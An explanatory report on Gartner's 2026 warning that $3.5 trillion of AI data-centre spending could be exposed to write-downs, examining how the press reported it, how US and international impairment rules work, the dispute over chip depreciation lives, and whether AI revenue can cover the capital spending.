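# How Gartner's $3.5 trillion AI write-down warning was received, and what it added to the 2026 argument over an AI bubble

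## What Gartner published and how the press reported it

In a press release of 14 October, Gartner (2026), an American research and advisory firm, warned that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure "could be exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030 if AI providers keep up their current pace of capital spending. This means that the buildings and machines in AI data centres might be worth much less to their owners than the owners' accounts state. The release drew on a longer research note for Gartner's clients. News outlets in several countries reported the figure within days, during a year-long argument over whether AI spending had become a bubble, with investment far above what later earnings could justify.

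### Who builds AI data centres and who pays for them

An AI data centre houses specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users, and the equipment that powers and cools the chips. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. Gartner uses the term AI provider for any company that builds or sells AI models, AI services or the computing behind them. Some of these companies could bear a loss much better than others. The hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have other profitable businesses to draw on. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in renting out computing built for AI. Many firms that sell AI models and applications own hardly any data centres and rent what they need.

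The people and companies who use AI should eventually pay for the construction. When a firm buys an AI assistant for its staff, the seller keeps part of the fee and passes part on to whoever owns the chips. Only the AI revenue that reaches the owners of AI data centres, called attributable revenue, can pay them back. They have to spend first, though, using other profits, share sales or loans. Some lenders had begun to hesitate by the autumn of 2026. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Gartner* (2026) that the Japanese group SoftBank faced higher borrowing costs in September as it tried to raise money for OpenAI.

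Two weeks before Gartner's October warning, Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reported for Axios that AI spending was running far ahead of revenue. The buildout was taking an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms took in their time. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, cites figures from the trade association BOMA showing that data centres made up nearly 46% of American private office construction in 2025, about $41.2 billion, against less than 5% a decade earlier. The gap between spending and revenue was already known, and Gartner added an estimate of how large it would still be in 2030 and how much asset value it might put at risk.

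The estimate depends on a few accounting terms, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a neocloud buys servers for $100 million and expects to use them for five years. Its accountants spread the cost over those years at $20 million a year, which is called depreciation. After two years the servers' value in the accounts, or carrying amount, is $60 million. Then a better chip comes out, rents for the old ones fall, and the company can recover no more than $35 million from the servers. The servers are now impaired, meaning that their carrying amount is higher than what accounting rules treat as recoverable. The company has to make a write-down of $25 million, which lowers the carrying amount to $35 million and records the difference as a loss.

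Return on invested capital (ROIC) is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the capital invested, so a profit of $12 million on $100 million of capital is a ROIC of 12%. Gartner uses 12% as its hurdle rate, the lowest return at which an investment counts as worthwhile. A company that earns 8% on its data centres has missed that hurdle and disappointed its investors, but it has made a profit and may have nothing to write down. Several press reports confused missing the hurdle rate with having to write down assets.

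### What Gartner is and what it sells

Gartner, founded in 1979 and based in Stamford, Connecticut, advises managers on technology and business. It is not an auditor or an investment bank. Its revenue was about $6.5 billion in 2025, mostly from subscriptions to its research. From April to June 2026, its Insights segment brought in $1.29 billion of its $1.68 billion in revenue, while conferences brought in $244 million and consulting $142 million (Gartner, 2026). The consulting arm offers senior executives custom analysis and hands-on help with technology projects, according to Gartner's annual report for 2024.

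Some of Gartner's customers belong to the industry that the warning is about. In its letter on 2024, Gartner told shareholders that technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of its contract value, roughly the yearly worth of its subscriptions. The firm also sells guidance on the consolidation it predicts. Its web page for AI vendors, *Create a Defensible Position in the $4.7T AI Market*, promotes a free e-book with a pitch that begins "Consolidation is coming. What side of it are you on?" Gartner had been predicting consolidation since at least a year before the warning. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) announced that the supply of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, far exceeded demand. It expected the weaker AI companies and their investors to lose out while incumbents with plenty of capital bought up the promising technology.

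Gartner's incentives are mixed, and they don't make the $3.5 trillion figure wrong. Predicting upheaval helps Gartner sell advice on surviving it, but may also annoy paying customers. Its business model does explain the form of the warning. Gartner wrote the research for people who plan products and buy technology, who need a rough idea of which suppliers might vanish. It didn't write it for investors who want to know how much to subtract from a company's profits in 2029.

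### The warning in full

*$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), published on the South African site IT-Online, reprints the release almost word for word. In the release, Will Sommer, a senior director analyst at Gartner, sets out the numbers. Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and a further $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030. Data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and to earn the 12% return. Gartner forecasts attributable revenue of at most $3.6 trillion. That leaves a revenue gap of at least $4.9 trillion, a figure the release does not state.

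If owners fail to earn a sustainable return on assets that lose value quickly, Gartner says, that "would almost certainly necessitate write-downs". If investment continues on its present path, more than $4 trillion in asset value could be exposed through 2032, and the 12% return would not arrive before the end of that year. Gartner also predicts that cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model will force over 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030.

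The research note is *Prepare for AI Market Consolidation: Capital Write-Downs Could Exceed $4 Trillion by 2032*. Dina (2026), in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* for the technology site The Next Web, reported that Sommer wrote it with Mark McDonald and John Lovelock. Hong quotes from the analysis in Fortune and gives figures that the release lacks: capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, and a yearly rate approaching $2 trillion by the end of that period. Sommer, McDonald and Lovelock advise "product leaders", the managers in charge of a company's products, to assume that far fewer companies will supply AI by the end of the decade. They warn that even a firm with no data centres of its own could suffer from unstable prices or the withdrawal of a model it relies on.

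Hong's figures help clarify that "current pace" in the release means spending that keeps growing about as Gartner expects, not a constant amount. If spending stayed at its 2026 level of nearly $1 trillion a year, it would total about $4 trillion from 2027 to 2030, about $2 trillion short of Gartner's $6 trillion figure for those years. Spending that starts at about $1 trillion in 2026 and grows by a little under a fifth each year would reach roughly $2 trillion in 2030 and total about $6 trillion over the same four years, which fits both the release and the note.

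A second ambiguity, which is harder to clear up, is whether the $3.5 trillion refers to what the assets originally cost or to their carrying amounts, which already allow for depreciation. Gartner did not say in the release. For 2030 it writes of "spending" exposed to impairment, and for 2032 of "asset value" exposed to write-down risk, which are different quantities. By the end of 2030, a company will have depreciated most of the cost of servers it bought in 2026, and it can write down only what remains. If the $3.5 trillion is the original cost, the largest possible write-down is therefore smaller than that.

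### Exposure and forecast loss

An exposure is the amount that owners could have to write down if stated conditions hold. Insurers use the word in much the same way. A company that insures $1 billion worth of houses on a flood plain has $1 billion exposed to flooding, and nobody takes this for a prediction that it will pay out $1 billion. To get from the exposure to an expected loss, one needs to know how likely the flood is and how much of the value it would destroy:

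*expected loss = probability that the conditions hold × share of the exposed value lost × exposure*

Gartner did not give the probability that the conditions would hold or the share of the $3.5 trillion exposure that would then be lost, so nobody can derive an expected loss from its release. For illustration, a probability of 50% and a lost share of 40% would give an expected loss of $0.7 trillion, while 90% and 80% would give about $2.5 trillion. Both results exclude whatever owners might lose if the conditions fail.

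Gartner's warning is conditional, but it comes close to forecasting that write-downs will happen. The condition is that spending stays on its path, and Gartner itself expects this, projecting $6 trillion for 2027 to 2030. Sommer also says, without any condition, that AI revenue "will be insufficient to support profitable returns" on all the planned spending, and write-downs are nearly certain once returns fail. A journalist who wrote that Gartner expects write-downs would therefore have been roughly right, but the release does not forecast that they will total $3.5 trillion.

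Gartner itself did not consistently distinguish write-downs from assets at risk of them. The title of the research note refers to "capital write-downs" that could exceed $4 trillion by 2032, while the release gives the same sum as the value of assets exposed to the risk of write-downs. Both use the word "could", but only the title describes a possible loss of that size, since an exposure of $4 trillion is compatible with a loss a quarter as large.

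If AI providers respond to the warning by cutting their spending plans, their exposure shrinks and the $3.5 trillion figure is never tested. Low write-downs in 2030 would then not show that Gartner had been wrong in 2026. Anyone judging the warning would first have to check what the companies had spent in the meantime.

### Which figures the press chose

Most outlets opened with the $3.5 trillion. *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) appeared in the New Indian Express on the day of the release. Bloomberg followed on 15 October, with the same sum "at write-down risk" in its headline. Sommer told Bloomberg's reporters of the AI companies, "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be," a remark that The Next Web repeated. A full-stack company owns every layer of the business, from data centres to customer-facing applications.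 The remark gives a reason for the consolidation that Gartner predicts, since several firms are each paying to build the same layers.

The Chinese finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) also led with the $3.5 trillion figure in *AI投资热潮暗藏风险 Gartner警告逾3.5万亿美元投资恐面临减值* (2026), a two-paragraph item from the news agency Cailianshe. The Thai site Posttoday (2026) did the same two weeks after the release, under a headline about AI infrastructure budgets at risk of loss and impairment by 2030. Hart's *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (2026), on a small AI news site, led with the figure too and covered the note along with the release. The opening sentence of International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026) gives the sum only as "trillions".

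Other reports focused on the mismatch between spending and revenue. The Register, a British technology site, did so on 14 October, and Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, followed two days later in Network World without mentioning the $3.5 trillion. Hong put the revenue gap in the headline, rounded up to nearly $5 trillion. ServerNews, summarising The Register, opened with the neoclouds. The Czech magazine Computertrends led with investors, who may lose trillions of dollars within four years according to Louda's *Investoři do AI mohou do čtyř let prodělat biliony dolarů, varuje Gartner*.

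| Report | Date (2026) | Led with | Condition of continued spending | Added to the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhruvaraj, New Indian Express | 14 October | $3.5 trillion | First sentence | Explanation of a write-down |
| Gibson, IT-Online | 15 October | $3.5 trillion | First sentence | Nothing |
| 东方财富网, from Cailianshe | 15 October | $3.5 trillion | Absent | Another remark by Sommer |
| ServerNews | 15 October | Neoclouds | Absent | Warnings from other institutions |
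| Cooter, Network World | 16 October | Revenue shortfall | Absent | A forecast by the consultancy Bain |
| Hart, Auton AI News | 17 October | $3.5 trillion | Only with the $4 trillion | Forecasts by other research firms |
| Dina, The Next Web | 17 October | $3.5 trillion | Second sentence | Sommer's words to Bloomberg, the note's authors |
| International Business Times | 19 October | "Trillions" | Not in the opening | Background on where the money goes |
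| Hong, Fortune | 21 October | $4.9 trillion gap | Fourth paragraph | Quotation from the note, construction data |
| Posttoday | 28 October | $3.5 trillion | First sentence of the text | Possible fates of neoclouds |
| Louda, Computertrends | Undated | Investors' losses | First sentence of the text | Reader poll on a bubble |

### What changed on the way

Leaving out the condition that capital spending continues at its "current pace" was less misleading than it might seem, because Gartner itself forecasts that spending path. The Eastmoney item instead gives a reason for the warning, which is that investment may outrun the revenue growth needed to support it. This is a fair account of Gartner's argument, but it doesn't tell readers that the companies could lower the risk by spending less. Reports that kept the condition sometimes changed its meaning. Posttoday wrote of capital spending that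 continues at today's *level*, which is the natural reading of "current pace" but is wrong on Gartner's own figures.

The shift from describing exposure towards describing losses matters more, and it happened mostly in headlines. Louda's article opens with an accurate sentence that keeps Gartner's "if", but its headline is about investors losing trillions. Posttoday's text follows the release, but its headline adds the Thai word for a loss to the word for impairment. Hart's article changes Gartner's "could be exposed to" to "faces". Translation also played some part. Louda's Czech word for write-downs, *odpisy*, can also mean ordinary depreciation, and the Czech sentence calls them "significant", an adjective Gartner did not use.

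Cooter's article departs furthest from the source. It ends by concluding from Gartner and Bain together that much AI infrastructure investment "is never going to make a return". Gartner's statements don't rule out a later return, or an earlier one on part of the spending. Sommer says that revenue through 2030 will be too low for profitable returns on all the planned spending, and the release puts the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest. Hong's headline also overstates the case, though less. An investment pays for itself when it recovers its costs, but the $8.5 trillion also includes a 12% return for the owners, so some of the "nearly $5 trillion" is profit that investors would have liked to make. Hong explains this some way into the article.

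Some reports dropped the word "independent" from Gartner's prediction about neoclouds. Gartner's phrase, "cease independent operations", covers a company that a larger rival buys and keeps running. Hart wrote that the neoclouds would cease operations altogether, and ServerNews wrote in its headline that they "may evaporate".

### Who checked the figures

As far as the articles show, hardly anyone tested Gartner's warning. Gibson, Louda and Posttoday stayed close to the release. The Eastmoney item adds Sommer's view, which is not in the release, that many neoclouds are moving into higher-margin software and services and that perhaps only a few will succeed. That comes from the same analyst, so it adds detail without testing the warning. The same is true of his comment to Bloomberg and of Hong's use of the research note, although Hong went beyond the release and reported numbers from the fuller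 document that let readers reconstruct the spending path.

Cooter, Hart and ServerNews set other institutions' estimates beside Gartner's. These give useful context and show that Gartner was not alone in its worry, but they are not a second opinion on its figure. A Bain forecast of what AI must earn in 2031 cannot confirm that $3.5 trillion of assets will be exposed in 2030, and Cooter concedes that the two firms "don't cover quite the same ground". An accountant who tests data centres for impairment, or the finance department of a company that owns some, would have been the obvious people to ask. Neither appears in the articles by Cooter, Hart, Gibson and Louda, or in those from ServerNews, Eastmoney and Posttoday.

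The eleven articles in the table and the reports by Bloomberg and The Register show that some outlets dropped the condition and some reported an exposure as a loss. They are too few to show how common either error was, and most come from trade and business publications, with none from television or radio. All thirteen reports also rely on one piece of research by three people at one firm. The appearance of the $3.5 trillion figure in outlets in Bengaluru, Prague and Bangkok therefore shows that the release spread widely, but it doesn't help establish whether the number is right.

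## When AI equipment has to be written down

The $3.5 trillion exposure in Gartner's warning becomes a loss in company accounts only where assets fail an accounting test, and equipment can earn a poor return for years without failing it. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and CoreWeave all report under American rules, whose test is more lenient than the international one towards equipment that earns little.

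### The American test

Under ASC 360, the American accounting rules on long-lived assets, a company tests its equipment when "events or changes in circumstances" suggest that it may not recover the carrying amount, according to Deloitte's *Overview of the Accounting and Reporting for Long-Lived Assets and Discontinued Operations*. It doesn't have to test every year. A collapse in the rents that AI chips earn would probably count as such a change. The launch of a better chip might not, if the company had allowed for it when it set the old chip's depreciation period.

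The company then tests its assets in the smallest group whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest of the business. A single server in a cluster of thousands earns nothing by itself, so the group will contain at least the whole cluster and may contain far more.

The company then forecasts the cash that the group will bring in, after running costs and including whatever the company gets for the equipment at the end. The forecast covers the remaining life of the group's primary asset, which Opportune's *Asset Impairment Questions and Answers for Long-Lived Assets* defines as the most significant source of the group's cash flows. Crowe's *6 questions on impairment of long-lived assets* says companies should forecast for the group as it stands and not count on speculative improvements. The forecast excludes interest payments because, as Deloitte's *Grouping Long-Lived Assets Classified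 as Held and Used* points out, two companies with the same assets could otherwise get different results if one had borrowed more.

The company adds up this cash without discounting it, so a dollar due in three years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. If the sum at least equals the carrying amount, the company writes nothing down, even if the equipment would sell for much less. If the sum is lower, the company estimates the equipment's fair value, the price a buyer would pay in the market, and writes the equipment down to that. The lower figure becomes the new cost of the assets, and the company can't raise it even if the market recovers.

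The invented neocloud's servers have a carrying amount of $60 million and three years left to run. If the company expects them to bring in $21 million a year, the total is $63 million and there is no write-down, even though yearly depreciation of $20 million leaves an operating profit of only $1 million, a return of less than 2% on the carrying amount. If it instead expects $19 million a year, the total of $57 million is less than the carrying amount, so the servers must be written down to fair value. Buyers who want a 12% return would pay about $46 million for that income, which makes the write-down about $14 million. A $2 million drop in expected yearly income has led to a loss of nearly a quarter of the carrying amount. Write-downs under American rules can therefore come late and suddenly.

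### The international test

Most countries outside the United States use or permit the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), or IAS 36, compares the carrying amount with a recoverable amount, which is the higher of two figures. One is what the company could sell the asset for, after the costs of selling. The other is value in use, the present value of the cash that the company expects from keeping the asset:

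*impairment loss = carrying amount − the higher of (fair value less selling costs) and (value in use)*

At the end of every reporting period, the company has to look for signs that an asset may need to be written down. These include a much steeper fall in the asset's value than age and normal use would explain, an adverse change in technology or the market, higher interest rates, equipment standing idle, and a total share value below the company's net assets. The company has to calculate the recoverable amount only if it finds such a sign.

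To calculate the value in use, the company discounts future cash at the return investors would demand from a similarly risky investment. At 12%, the neocloud's $21 million a year for three years is worth about $50 million today. Unless it could sell the servers for more than that, it would record a loss of about $10 million on equipment that passes the American test.

The international test can therefore make a return below 12% matter if investors in such assets demand 12%. It still differs from Gartner's hurdle. Gartner measures the return after tax, while IAS 36 uses a pre-tax discount rate. The test also counts only future returns on the amount still on the books, so an owner that earned almost nothing in 2027 and 2028 could pass in 2030 if the following years looked good. An owner with long contracts from reliable customers might also justify a rate well below 12%.

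IAS 36 also requires a company to reverse a write-down, except on goodwill, when better estimates raise the asset's recoverable amount. The reversal cannot raise the asset's value above the carrying amount it would have had without the write-down. After another year of depreciation, the neocloud's servers would be carried at about $34 million, and a recovery in rents could raise that to $40 million at most. So companies using international standards could later report gains that reverse some of their losses from a slump, while an American company would show the recovery only through lower depreciation and higher profits in later years.

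### Why a hyperscaler may record no write-down

Under both sets of rules, strong assets can offset weak ones in the same group. Suppose a hyperscaler has AI servers with a carrying amount of $50 billion and expected cash flows of $40 billion, and other cloud equipment with a carrying amount of $30 billion and expected cash flows of $90 billion. If it tests the AI servers alone, they fail. If it tests everything together, it compares $130 billion of expected cash flows with a carrying amount of $80 billion and records no write-down.

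A company can't choose the larger group just because it is convenient. Deloitte lists facts that may justify it, such as assets that the company has to run together, interchangeable assets, and large shared operating costs. A haulier whose lorries can replace one another may be able to test its whole fleet as one group. Both rulebooks use the example of a bus company with five routes, one of which loses money. The company tests all five as one group because its contract with the city requires it to run them all. A cloud company that moves work between data centres and sells AI together with storage and databases could make a similar argument.

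The argument has limits. Deloitte does not accept shared back-office functions, such as payroll and finance, as enough to justify a larger group. A data centre that a hyperscaler rents out whole to one AI developer has its own income and costs, so it would be hard to group with an advertising business. Under IAS 36, assets also form their own group if their output has an active market, even if the owner uses all of it. Companies already trade hours of chip time at published prices, and an auditor might have to decide whether that market is active enough. In *AI Is Reshaping Technology's Capital Architecture and the Accounting Conversation Is Following*, the accounting adviser Riveron expects such grouping decisions to matter more as AI hardware and software become harder to separate.

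Neoclouds have fewer other assets to group with their AI equipment. Most of that equipment does the same job, so a fall in rents affects all of it at once. The same slump might produce a large write-down at a neocloud and none at a hyperscaler with identical chips. The hyperscaler's shareholders would still lose money, but the loss would appear as years of lower profit rather than one large charge.

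Once equipment meets the American accounting criteria for being held for sale, its owner has to value it at no more than the expected price less selling costs, even if the cash expected from using it would have avoided a write-down. Some neoclouds have little freedom to sell, though. In *The Second Contract*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale exclude servers with AI chips from the usual permissions to sell assets.

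Sommer's near-certainty that poor returns would lead to write-downs is therefore too strong for companies under American rules. It is justified only if the owners won't recover the equipment's remaining book value. Gartner's $8.5 trillion includes the 12% return, so it is higher than the revenue below which the American test would require write-downs.

### How much could be left on the books in 2030

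The table below estimates the carrying amount of AI infrastructure at the end of 2030, which is the upper limit for write-downs at that date. The estimate is illustrative and not Gartner's. It uses invented yearly spending figures that fit Gartner's totals, and assumes that all purchases happen in the middle of the year and that owners depreciate everything evenly over six years. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

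| Year of purchase | Spending | Years in use by end of 2030 | Share not yet depreciated | Left on the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 8% | 0.04 |
| 2026 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2027 | 1.10 | 3.5 | 42% | 0.46 |
| 2028 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 58% | 0.79 |
| 2029 | 1.60 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.20 |
| 2030 | 1.95 | 0.5 | 92% | 1.79 |
| Total | 7.50 | | 60% | 4.53 |

On these assumptions, a $3.5 trillion write-down at that date would wipe out about 77% of the $4.5 trillion on the books. This is conceivable only in a severe collapse, since two-thirds of that total would be equipment less than two years old. Nobody had yet bought any of the newer equipment when Gartner issued its warning.

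If Gartner's $3.5 trillion is instead the original cost, and the exposed assets are typical of the whole, owners would already have depreciated about 40% of it, leaving only about $2.1 trillion to write down.

A six-year life is too short for much of the spending. Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, according to its accounts on edgar.tools (2026), and land, buildings and related assets made up the rest. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* shows that on the same date Meta had $98.0 billion of servers and network assets, $55.6 billion of buildings and $50.5 billion of construction in progress, all before depreciation. Amazon depreciates buildings over as long as forty years and heavy equipment over ten to thirteen years, according to its filing on edgar.tools. The next table therefore includes cases in which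 40% of the spending goes on assets that last twenty years, a rough average for buildings and power equipment. It also shows the effect of a shorter life for the chips.

| Assumed useful lives | Left on the books at end of 2030 | A $3.5 trillion write-down as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Six years for everything | $4.5 trillion | 77% |
| Five years for everything | $4.0 trillion | 88% |
| Four years for everything | $3.4 trillion | More than the whole |
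| Six years for 60%, twenty years for 40% | $5.4 trillion | 65% |
| Four years for 60%, twenty years for 40% | $4.7 trillion | 75% |

Longer-lived buildings leave more value on the books, but in one respect they make a $3.5 trillion write-down harder to imagine. If chips are depreciated over six years and buildings over twenty, chips account for only $2.7 trillion of the book value at the end of 2030. Even if every chip became worthless, the buildings and power equipment would have to lose another $0.8 trillion to reach that total. They might not lose that much, because an owner can fill them with newer chips.

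Shorter chip lives have the opposite effect, because owners who depreciate everything over four years instead of six charge about $1.2 trillion more against their profits by the end of 2030 and have that much less to write down afterwards. The money is lost either way, but faster depreciation spreads more of the loss over the years before 2030 instead of leaving it for a possible write-down.

The example leaves out equipment from before 2025, which would add a little to the 2030 figure. It also starts depreciating everything immediately, although companies don't depreciate a data centre while it is under construction. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, and unfinished projects on that scale would also raise the 2030 figure.

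### The dispute over chip lifetimes

Companies largely make their own estimates of how long their chips will last, and in November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of overestimating. Burry became famous through *The Big Short*, a book and film about people who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (2026) recounts his claim that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, designs them to be obsolete in 12 to 18 months, while buyers spread the cost over four to six years. Burry estimated that this would understate depreciation by up to $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 and raise the sector's earnings by roughly 20%. According to National Law Review, he based his calculation on a life of two to three years instead of the companies' figures.

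In *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears*, written for Bloomberg, Bryant (2025) also argued that nineteenth-century railways and 1990s fibre-optic cables long outlasted the booms that paid for them, whereas AI chips last perhaps five years. This is a good reason to worry about how quickly the companies must recover their investment. But it gives little support to the claim that their accounts are wrong, because they already assume a lifespan close to five years.

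Burry's argument is weakest when it infers a chip's useful life from Nvidia's product cycle, because companies can keep using old chips after a new model comes out. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and CoreWeave's, Michael Intrator, denied that chips are obsolete after 18 months, pointing to customer contracts and the value that older chips keep, according to Briefly. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

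SiliconANGLE (2025) described how a chip can stay useful as it ages. It trains the most advanced models for a year or two, runs finished models for users (inference) in its third and fourth years, and then handles routine internal jobs. This is plausible, but each later use earns less, and the last requires enough routine work for the huge number of chips now on order. Nvidia and CoreWeave also have an obvious interest in long chip lives, but Moody's Ratings (2026), a credit rating agency with less at stake, likewise put the useful life of key data-centre technology at four to six years.

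*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the useful lives of servers from the companies' latest annual reports. The reports don't list AI chips separately, so the figures cover servers in general.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Some servers and network equipment from six to five, January 2025 | 2025 depreciation up $1.4 billion, net income down $1.0 billion |
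| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers to 5.5, January 2025 | 2025 depreciation down $2.92 billion, net income up $2.59 billion |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | From five to six, January 2023 | 2023 expenses down $20 million |

Amazon and Meta changed the estimated useful lives of their servers in opposite directions on the same day. Amazon cut its estimate to five years, citing in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". That is an important concession to Burry's side, although Amazon did not go as low as two or three years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* shows that Meta had already gone from four years to five before it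 went to 5.5. The last increase added $1.00 to its 2025 earnings per share. A Hudson Labs table of recent changes lists smaller companies that also lengthened their estimates, including Kyndryl, DigitalOcean and Fastly, which all went from five years to six. Kyndryl's change improved its pre-tax income by about $180 million in the year to March 2025.

Amazon attributed its $1.4 billion cost largely to the speed of AI development, but that cost is extra depreciation, not a write-down. An owner whose chips are ageing faster than expected can often shorten their estimated useful lives long before the chips fail an impairment test. Under IAS 36, companies that find a sign of impairment should consider whether to change the asset's useful life, even if they record no loss.

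### What older chips still earn

Physical wear seems to be a minor problem. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud retired Nvidia's P100 chip nine years after its launch and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. The often-quoted yearly failure rate of 9% comes from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model, but Meta counted interruptions to the work, and a restart fixes most chip memory errors. At an American supercomputing centre that counted replacements, the yearly rate was 0.36% for the A100 chip and 0.82% for the newer H100. These rates rest on only six replaced cards, but both are far below 9%.

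AI chips lose value through falling rental prices more than through physical wear. According to Zeoli, an hour on an H100 cost more than $8 in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts had dropped to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. By March 2026 the contract price had risen to $2.35, as customers had taken all the capacity available at short notice. The older A100 cost $4.10 an hour at Amazon in 2020 and from $1.02 to $1.58 six years later, a decline of about 18% a year. Powering and housing it costs only about $0.40 an hour, so it is still profitable to run. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

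Zeoli also calculated the earnings of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, a price that includes its share of the server and network. Rented out 70% of the time, it brings in $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second, $14,700 in its third and about $12,000 in each of the next three. On these figures, a six-year accounting life looks reasonable, and a life of two or three years would fully depreciate the chip while it was still earning about $12,000 or more a year.

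The same figures allow a rough impairment test. After three years the chip's carrying amount is $20,000, and at $2.35 an hour it will bring in about $36,000 more, so it easily passes the American test. It would fail if the price fell to about $1.49. At the low of $1.70 it would still pass, with about $24,000 to come. But discounted at 12%, that income is worth only about $19,000, so under international rules the owner would record a small loss unless it could sell the chip for more. Zeoli's running costs cover only power and space. Including staff, software and repairs would mean the chip failed at a higher hourly price.

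In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026), an accounting professor, warns that old chips still working doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment pays. He also points out that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Rents swing in the same way. Zeoli's H100 earned nearly a third of its six-year income in its first year, when chips were desperately short. Gartner's warning is mainly about chips that companies will buy from 2027 to 2030, and if its revenue forecast is right, many of those will enter a glut and won't earn such a large first-year income.

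Zeoli's own criticism of the companies is about when they record depreciation. A chip earns most when it is new, but straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year, so profits look too high at first and too low later. Car-rental firms avoid this by adjusting depreciation to used-car prices. Lenders are careful too. Zeoli reports that loans secured on AI chips fall due over three to five years, although Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's lenders agreed to six-year straight-line depreciation in its accounts.

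In a fleet of constant size, the flattering and unflattering years would cancel out. But the actual fleet is young because it is growing fast. In Zeoli's model, depreciation takes 31% of the cash the chips earn if the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% if it stops growing. A halt in construction would therefore cut the owners' profit margins by about nine percentage points, even if rents held up and the owners wrote nothing down.

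## Whether AI revenue can cover the spending

Whether an owner has to write down AI equipment depends mostly on how much revenue it will still bring in. Gartner expects AI revenue of at most $3.6 trillion through 2030, short of the $8.5 trillion needed, of which $7.5 trillion is capital spending from 2025 onwards.

The subtraction behind the $4.9 trillion revenue gap is correct, but the $8.5 trillion in required revenue is oddly high. Gartner seems to require owners to recover the whole cost of their equipment by the end of 2030, even if they switched it on only a few months earlier. Companies normally measure ROIC year by year, and on that basis a 12% return on the same spending requires roughly $5.5 trillion in revenue. That leaves a gap of about $2 trillion, which is still very large, even assuming that AI revenue nearly quadruples between 2026 and 2030.

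### The spending forecast

In the release, which Gibson reprinted, Sommer calls the capital spending "announced" in one sentence and "planned" in another, and describes most of it as a forecast. These are different degrees of commitment. Companies have to pay for chips they have contracted to buy, but they are not obliged to spend what is forecast for 2029.

It is unclear from Gartner's other forecasts what the $7.5 trillion includes. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide spending of $822 billion on data centre systems in 2026, up from $506 billion in 2025. In May, Gartner (2026) had put AI infrastructure spending for 2026 at $1.43 trillion, but that category includes devices and rented AI computing. The October figure of nearly $1 trillion lies between the two. Different definitions could explain why the three figures differ, but the release doesn't define AI infrastructure precisely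 enough to reconcile them.

The forecasts for later years also change a lot. Software Strategies Blog reported that Gartner's databook for the third quarter of 2026 put spending on data centre systems in 2030 at $2.16 trillion, which was $794.9 billion, or 58%, more than the previous quarter's forecast. Gartner attributed the increase to hyperscalers, neoclouds and government AI programmes adding capacity faster than it had expected.

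An upward revision like this widens Gartner's revenue gap almost dollar for dollar. Another $0.8 trillion of capital spending in 2030 would raise the $8.5 trillion requirement by at least $0.8 trillion, even though owners would have had the extra equipment for only about six months on average.

### What the $8.5 trillion includes

Gartner's list of what the $8.5 trillion has to cover leaves out electricity, staff and repairs. Capital spending takes up $7.5 trillion, and the remaining $1 trillion is too little to cover these costs along with everything else.

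Running costs are small compared with the price of the chips, but the total is large. Zeoli's rental figures for Nvidia's H100 imply that power and space cost about $2,400 a year for a chip bought for $40,000, or 6% of the purchase price. If 60% of AI capital spending goes on servers and networks, power and space for them would cost about $0.6 trillion through 2030. Some of that is rent for buildings, which Gartner may already count as capital spending. Staff, software and repairs would add to the total.

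The remaining $1 trillion is also too little to cover a 12% return every year. On the illustrative spending path that fits Gartner's totals, with six-year depreciation, a 12% yearly return on the carrying amount comes to about $1.5 trillion after tax. A single 12% mark-up on the $7.5 trillion would be $0.9 trillion, leaving $0.1 trillion for financing within the $8.5 trillion total. If Gartner calculated it that way, it added only one year's return to six years of spending.

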